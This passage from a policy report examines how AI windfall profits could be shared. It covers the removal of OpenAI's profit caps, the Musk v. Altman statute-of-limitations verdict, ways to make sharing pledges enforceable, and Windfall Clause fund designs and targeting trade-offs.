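A listing would also let many more stockholders sue. Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can challenge how a public benefit corporation balances its duties only if they own at least 2 percent of its shares, which is $25 billion of OpenAI stock at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Once a company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough. That would be affordable for a charity or pension fund that wanted OpenAI Group to take its public purpose seriously, or for an investor who thought the directors were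 giving too much away. In either case, the court would usually defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest.

The public would probably learn more about the existing terms, too. Companies that sell shares to the public must generally file their important contracts, which could reveal how many shares the Foundation's warrant covers. But companies may black out sensitive passages, as OpenAI and Amazon did with the event that triggers Amazon's later investment.

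### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and later sued Altman and Brockman for turning the charity into a business that made them rich. Two claims went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026: breach of charitable trust, which means misusing assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. Musk also accused Microsoft of assisting the breach.

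AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman to leave the board. Musk's expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk was trying to damage a competitor.

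The jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the claim for breach of charitable trust, and he filed the lawsuit in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he was far too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. (The caps formally lasted until 2025.)

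On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including those against Microsoft. On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

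This decision did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, though OpenAI's lawyer called it a decision of substance. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The court appears not to have ruled as of early December 2026. Even if Musk won the appeal, he might need a second trial to prove the breach.

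Time limits on lawsuits are a particular danger for profit-sharing terms, because a company can weaken the terms in stages. OpenAI first accepted investment with capped returns, then reportedly agreed that a cap could grow, and finally removed the caps. Someone who sues at the first stage can show little loss, but by the last stage the time limit may have passed. The lawsuit did at least make public Microsoft's caps and other secret terms.

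### Why the caps were easy to remove

Almost everyone whose consent OpenAI needed in 2025 gained something from ending the caps. Investors no longer had a limit on their returns, and the nonprofit received valuable shares. Most of the nonprofit's directors also helped run the business. The people who might have received the returns above the caps had no vote and no right to sue.

Only the attorneys general were not parties to the bargain, and the nonprofit's share grew while they were reviewing it. In January 2025 its future stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. The nonprofit ended up with 26 percent. The attorneys general probably contributed to the increase, though critics and a rising valuation may also have helped. But most of the conditions the attorneys general published concern safety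 and control.

Microsoft's revenue share was harder to change because Microsoft was entitled to the money, could sue for it and would lose by giving it up. OpenAI therefore had to offer something in exchange for a limit on the payments. A sharing term is weak when everyone who can waive it would gain by doing so and its beneficiaries can't sue to enforce it.

The Windfall Clause is harder to change, because the company's contract is with the distributor, which would lose a great deal by releasing the company from its pledge. But if the company chose the distributor's managers, the two could agree to a change as easily as OpenAI's two boards can.

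### Making a term harder to waive

OpenAI could have promised the profits above its caps to an outside charity and given that charity the right to refuse any change. An independent charity would probably have demanded more than the $130 billion of shares that the Foundation accepted, since even the simplest estimate valued the claim at $228 billion. It might also have demanded so much that OpenAI lost its funding, and the claim would then have lost most of its value.

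The right to sue doesn't guarantee full payment. If a charity is owed $100 billion but has only a one-in-four chance of winning in court, it gains on average by settling for anything above $25 billion. A poor charity might sell its claim for even less, years before anyone expects a windfall. The contract could require a court or an attorney general to approve any settlement, and could give several charities the right to sue so that the company can't escape its obligation by settling with just one. Giving each charity a veto over every amendment would go too far, because any one of them could then block a sensible correction.

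A company can also hand over shares in advance. It then can't stop the gift by refusing to pay, although it can dilute the shares or postpone dividends. If a pledge depends on a trigger, the company could place non-voting shares with an outside trustee, who would give them to charity if profits passed a threshold and return them to the company if a deadline came first. If the company disputed that the trigger had been met, it would have to sue the trustee to get the shares back, whereas under an ordinary pledge the charity has to sue the company.

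Small early payments would help for a similar reason. OpenAI's nonprofit never received any profit above the caps, so nobody's budget shrank when the caps ended. A distributor that had collected $1.5 billion a year, roughly what NVIDIA would owe now under the Windfall Clause, would have staff, grant recipients and lawyers who would notice a missed payment at once. It could also sue while the company was still small enough to take a court order seriously. Each missed payment would normally start its own time limit for suing, so the distributor would be less likely to lose for suing too late, as Musk did.

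All of this depends on independent trustees. Courts, universities or several governments could appoint them for fixed terms and bar them from working for the company or holding its shares. A smaller change, which OpenAI could make immediately, is to let only directors who serve solely on the Foundation's board vote on the Foundation's dealings with the Group. That would leave the decision to Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The Foundation would need to appoint more such directors, because two people are too few for such large decisions and they would still serve alongside nine colleagues.

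Publishing the terms costs little and would make the other remedies work better. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has weakened its warrant or the safety committee's contract if they have never read either. A company could promise to publish every sharing term, and every proposed change, 90 days before it takes effect. That would give an attorney general more time than California's 21 days and make clear when the time limit for a lawsuit began. Companies have few good reasons to hide what they have promised to the public, though they can fairly keep prices and technical details from their competitors.

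### A company that courts cannot compel

When a company ignores a court order to pay, other people have to enforce the order. Banks freeze its accounts, officials seize its property and police may arrest its executives. These measures work against today's companies because they need banks, buildings and customers in countries where court orders are enforced. A company with AGI might be harder to compel. The government might depend on its systems for defence and choose not to confront it, or the company might move its models and money to a country that promised to protect it.

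Money deposited in advance would help enforce only modest debts. If a company stood to lose a $10 billion deposit by refusing to pay $5 billion, it would pay. But if it owed $488 billion a year, as in the Windfall Clause's example for 2060, refusing would save it far more than the deposit. A deposit large enough to prevent this would use up money that developers need for computing.

Ordinary shares may protect a charity better than a separate pledge, even though both depend on the same courts. A company can break a pledge to a charity while treating its investors well. But if the charity holds the same class of shares as founders, employees and pension funds, the company can't easily withhold the charity's dividends without withholding theirs. All of them would then have a reason to fight, and some would be powerful. To keep this protection, the charity should avoid special shares that the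 company could treat worse than the rest.

This protection lasts only while the company's leaders need other people. Employees can refuse to work for a company that openly defies a court, and suppliers can stop delivering chips and electricity. If AGI could do the employees' work and run its own supply chain, the few people who controlled it could ignore both investors and charities, and a share would give its holder no more protection than a pledge.

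## Who receives the money and who decides

Even if a company pays everything it owes, somebody has to decide who gets the money, what form it takes and who can change those decisions later. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that the Windfall Clause report mostly covers getting companies to commit, the "top of the funnel", and leaves much of the question of how to spend the money to later work. The report does offer some tests and three rough designs.

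### Four tests for a distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues judge the distributor of a company's windfall payments by four tests:

- Effectiveness: it does as much good as possible with each dollar or, under a narrower aim, repairs as much as possible of the harm that AI causes.
- Accountability: powerful people can't steer the money towards their own interests. Safeguards include written reasons for major decisions, a second person's approval for each payment, and rewards for whistleblowers.
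- Legitimacy: the people the money is meant for have some say, for example by electing managers or suing them.
- Acceptance by the companies: signing gives them something they want, such as good publicity or some influence over the spending.

These tests can conflict. Giving a company influence over the spending might persuade it to sign, but it makes the distributor less accountable to everyone else. A distributor that cared only about effectiveness would spend most of its money in the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might reject a fund that gave them nothing.

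O'Keefe thinks accountability and legitimacy matter more here than in ordinary philanthropy, because an organisation with this much money would start to resemble a government. In the report's example for 2060, one company owes $488 billion a year. That is almost 500 times the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation promised to give within a year, according to Beaty (2026), *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*.

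### Three designs from 2020

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would work like a very large grant-making foundation. The company would pay the fund automatically, and experts in fields such as public health and economics would give grants to projects with good evidence behind them. Several managers from different countries would have to approve each grant, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. The fund could also limit how much any one country receives, so a government that corrupted a manager would gain little.

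State attorneys general have little incentive to sue a charity's managers, so O'Keefe and colleagues borrow an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. The fund's charter would give an outside party, called a contract plaintiff, the right to monitor the managers and sue them. This would make them more accountable, but the people who benefit from the grants would still have no part in choosing the managers.

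The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. Trustees would invest the company's payments or hand them out, and beneficiaries could sue trustees who broke their duties. O'Keefe suggests setting up one trust for about every 100,000 people to keep the system manageable. A world of ten billion people would need 100,000 trusts, each receiving about $4.9 million a year from the example debt. Paying ten employees $50,000 each would use about a tenth of that.

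The trust could also offer to buy the company or some of its assets, perhaps with the consent of most beneficiaries. Investors would like this because it would return some of the money to them. The public would then own part of the business but have less cash to spend.

The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. An oversight body would receive the money and divide it among teams, or "pods", specialising in fields such as health and infrastructure. The pods could hire researchers or buy computing power, and the oversight body could close pods that performed badly. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives might sit on its board.

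AI companies would bring useful expertise, but they would also be the pods' obvious suppliers. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a company deduct donated services from its debt if a pod had requested them. The contract would need a rule for pricing these services. If a company spent $400 million to provide computing with a list price of $1 billion, deducting the list price would save it $600 million.

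### Equal payments or payments to the poorest

The table divides the $488 billion among different groups and leaves out the cost of delivering the money. The figure of 15 million displaced workers is a Goldman Sachs forecast of how many Americans could lose their jobs over a ten-year transition to AI, cited in TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors*.

| Who shares the money | Yearly payment to each person |
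| --- | --- |
| Everyone alive (10 billion people) | $49 |
| The poorest tenth of the world (1 billion) | $490 |
| Everyone in the United States (342 million) | $1,430 |
| Displaced American workers (15 million) | $32,500 |

An extra $49 would raise an income of $1,000 a year by about 5 percent and an income of $50,000 by 0.1 percent, so most of the good from equal payments would come from the small share that went to poor people. A payment of $490 to each of the poorest billion people could largely end extreme poverty as it exists today. Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* estimates that reducing the extreme poverty rate from 12 to 1 percent in 23 countries would cost about $170 billion a year, or less than $500 per person.

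*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reaches a similar result from household surveys in 34 countries, where 76 percent of the world's poor live. Reducing extreme poverty there from 13 to 1 percent would cost $211 billion a year, which implies a worldwide cost of about 0.28 percent of gross world product (GWP). If governments knew exactly how far each household was below the poverty line, the cost would be only 0.08 percent. Real programmes have much less information, so they pay some people too much and others too little.

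Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative formula, a company would owe 0.28 percent of gross world product (GWP) once its profits reached about 2.4 percent of GWP. With GWP at $120 trillion, that profit would be $2.8 trillion, more than ten times what NVIDIA earned in its latest four quarters. Paying $490 to everyone now alive would cost about $4 trillion, or 3.3 percent of GWP. Even a company with profits of 10 percent of GWP would owe little more than half that amount.

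Targeting would help the poorest more than equal payments even if it worked badly. If half the money went to the wrong people, the poorest tenth would still receive an average of $244 each, five times the equal payment. But some very poor people would get nothing because an official or an algorithm had misclassified them. Equal payments avoid that mistake, and nobody loses them by earning more. They also give people in rich countries a reason to support the fund, though $49 a year is a weak incentive.

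A fund could also divide half the money equally and give the other half to the poorest tenth. Most people would then receive $24 each, and those in the poorest tenth would receive $268 each. All these figures are based on the assumption that poverty in 2060 will look like poverty today. If AGI destroyed jobs faster than it lowered prices, many more people might need help by the time a company owed anything.

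### Workers who lose their jobs to AI

A fund for displaced workers and a fund for the poor would send money to different places. The share of jobs threatened by generative AI is more than three times as high in rich countries as in poorer ones, according to a World Bank report described in Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Poorer countries could still suffer badly. Yelizarova warns in *The Missing Institution* that companies may bring factory work home once robots cost less than the cheapest foreign labour, and that the countries losing those jobs would have the least money to help people.

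American nonprofits began a trial of payments to displaced workers in March 2026. The AI Dividend gives each person $1,000 a month for a year without conditions, starting with 25 to 50 people, according to AI Coachella Valley's *First AI-Specific Cash Assistance Program Launches as UBI Debate Accelerates* (2026). Its initial $300,000 would cover 25 people if the program had no other costs. The organisers hoped to distribute $3 million in 2026, enough for 250 people, and asked AI companies to contribute. They plan to follow the recipients through 2027, according to Gadget Review's *Laid Off by AI?*. A trial this small can show how people use the money, but it can't show much about how payments to millions would affect wages or prices.

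The trial's staff also have to decide whether AI caused each person's loss. Employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and a graduate who never gets a first job has no layoff to cite. Staff can examine each case when there are a few dozen recipients, but a fund for millions would need a simpler rule, and many people would dispute its decisions.

A negative income tax avoids this problem because the government pays anyone with a low income, whatever the reason. Suppose it guarantees $12,000 a year and reduces the payment by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and the payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 policies on labour, welfare and taxation, and recommends a negative income tax as the central policy in a phased response. The comparison was an automated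 evaluation with multiple agents, so it is weaker evidence than a trial. To run a negative income tax, the government has to know what people earn, which is difficult where many work informally for cash.

### Cash, services or access to AI

The Collective Intelligence Project and the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries for the Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services such as health care and housing, and 10 percent chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent wanted cash sent directly to people, and 9 percent wanted government grants or better public services.

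The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Other answers support this, since 56 percent of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right, and nearly half named corruption as a concern about an AI wealth fund. But the two questions also concern different organisations, so someone could trust their government and still doubt that a distant global fund could run a local hospital.

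The respondents came from an online recruitment service, and 67 percent were under 35. The researchers describe the survey as a structured dialogue rather than a representative poll, so the difference between the two answers is more informative than the percentage for either one.

Cash may also fail to replace what people value about work. In the same survey, 52 percent preferred a future with guaranteed jobs and 39 percent preferred one with a guaranteed income. Supporters of guaranteed jobs often mentioned purpose and social connection. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that one pod of the AI for Good Fund could pay people for useful activities that have no natural market, such as studying or taking part in their community, but somebody would have to decide which activities count.

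People who are given shares may also sell them for too little. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state-owned companies. Many people needed money and didn't understand what the vouchers might be worth, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became extremely rich. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better because it explained its scheme to the public and had a steadier economy. A fund that keeps the shares and pays out the returns would prevent such sales, although people in urgent need would have to wait for their money.

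Some researchers would share AI itself. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that current development could exclude billions of people from the technology's benefits. In *The case for a global push on pro-development AI*, Klinova proposes complementing wealth-sharing by building AI for the needs of lower-income countries with the communities that will use it. A medical model is of little use to a clinic without reliable electricity, so sharing AI often has to include ordinary infrastructure.

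### From a global fund to policy advice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, tried to turn the 2020 trust design into a working institution. In *The Windfall Trust*, the institute describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity but pay the most economically vulnerable people first, until everyone had a minimum income. The fund's rules would have to state that order clearly, because a trustee with equal duties to everyone could otherwise be sued for paying some people before others.

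Early plans for the Windfall Trust included several possible legal forms, among them a Guernsey trust and a waqf, an Islamic perpetual trust. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* estimates that a prototype would take about a year and $100,000 if lawyers worked for free, and that a more sophisticated version would take over five years. The Future of Life Institute began turning the project into a separate nonprofit in late 2024.

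Since then the new organisation has done more to advise governments than to build a fund. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* collects policies for dealing with AI's economic effects and offers help with national plans. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls the organisation a "policy accelerator". In August 2026 it received one of 14 grants announced in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The grants total $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's services. The Windfall Trust will expand its working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and start another on international coordination.

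OpenAI says technology companies shouldn't make these choices alone. Its grants average about $71,000 in cash, which is probably too little to make an organisation dependent on OpenAI. Still, a group that may one day recommend how much OpenAI should pay would be more convincing if it didn't take OpenAI's money.

Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, argues for a global dividend that begins in the poorest communities and expands as money becomes available. She considers the payments a right rather than charity because AI depends on knowledge that people everywhere helped create. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 46 percent gave this reason for sharing AI wealth, while 32 percent chose compensation for lost jobs. Sixty-four percent would start with the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused the poverty there.

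### A country, the world or a company's foundation

Voters can replace the leaders of a national fund, and courts can settle disputes over it, but the fund leaves out most of the people AGI would affect. The United States, for example, has about 4 percent of the world's population. Americans may support a national fund even if it helps no one else. In the survey TechRadar describes, 69 percent of them supported putting half of AI companies' stock in a state-owned fund.

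Other countries could create their own funds. In Britain, the think tank IPPR (2026) has called for a sovereign AI fund, and *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), by a member of parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and poor countries have few AI customers whose purchases they could tax.

A global distributor could include everyone, but there is no obvious authority to oversee it. Tuvalu would have as much say as India if each country had one vote, while India and China would together have about 35 percent of the votes if they were allocated by population. Some governments might also cut their own support for people once they receive payments from abroad.

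Of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents, 52 percent preferred to begin with a small team of experts, and 69 percent preferred a large representative council once the fund became global. Asked how to choose the council, 48 percent wanted members selected mainly for expertise, 34 percent wanted them elected and 11 percent wanted them appointed by government. Experts may make better grants, but selecting for expertise does not settle who would choose the experts or who could dismiss them.

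A company's own foundation can act without waiting for a law or a treaty. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* expresses interest in testing ways to give people lasting stakes in AI, and in testing which institutions should run them. But the public can't vote out the foundation's directors. That may be acceptable for experiments costing a few million dollars, but it is much harder to defend for a permanent system that people depend on to afford food.

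How much a fund needs an accountable authority depends partly on how much its managers can decide. Experts who choose among thousands of projects have great power, while an office that must send everyone the same amount has very little. A formula for paying the poorest falls between the two, because somebody has to measure poverty. A global fund could therefore start with cash payments set by a published formula, and add research grants once it had a council that people accepted.

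A formula protects recipients only if the people in charge can't easily change it. Alaska can reduce its residents' yearly oil payments when the state budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects those payments, and children's shares stay in trust until they become adults, according to Yelizarova. Both systems depend on an existing government with its own courts. A global fund would have to rely on the courts of the country where it was based, and people elsewhere would need the right to sue there and enough money to do so.
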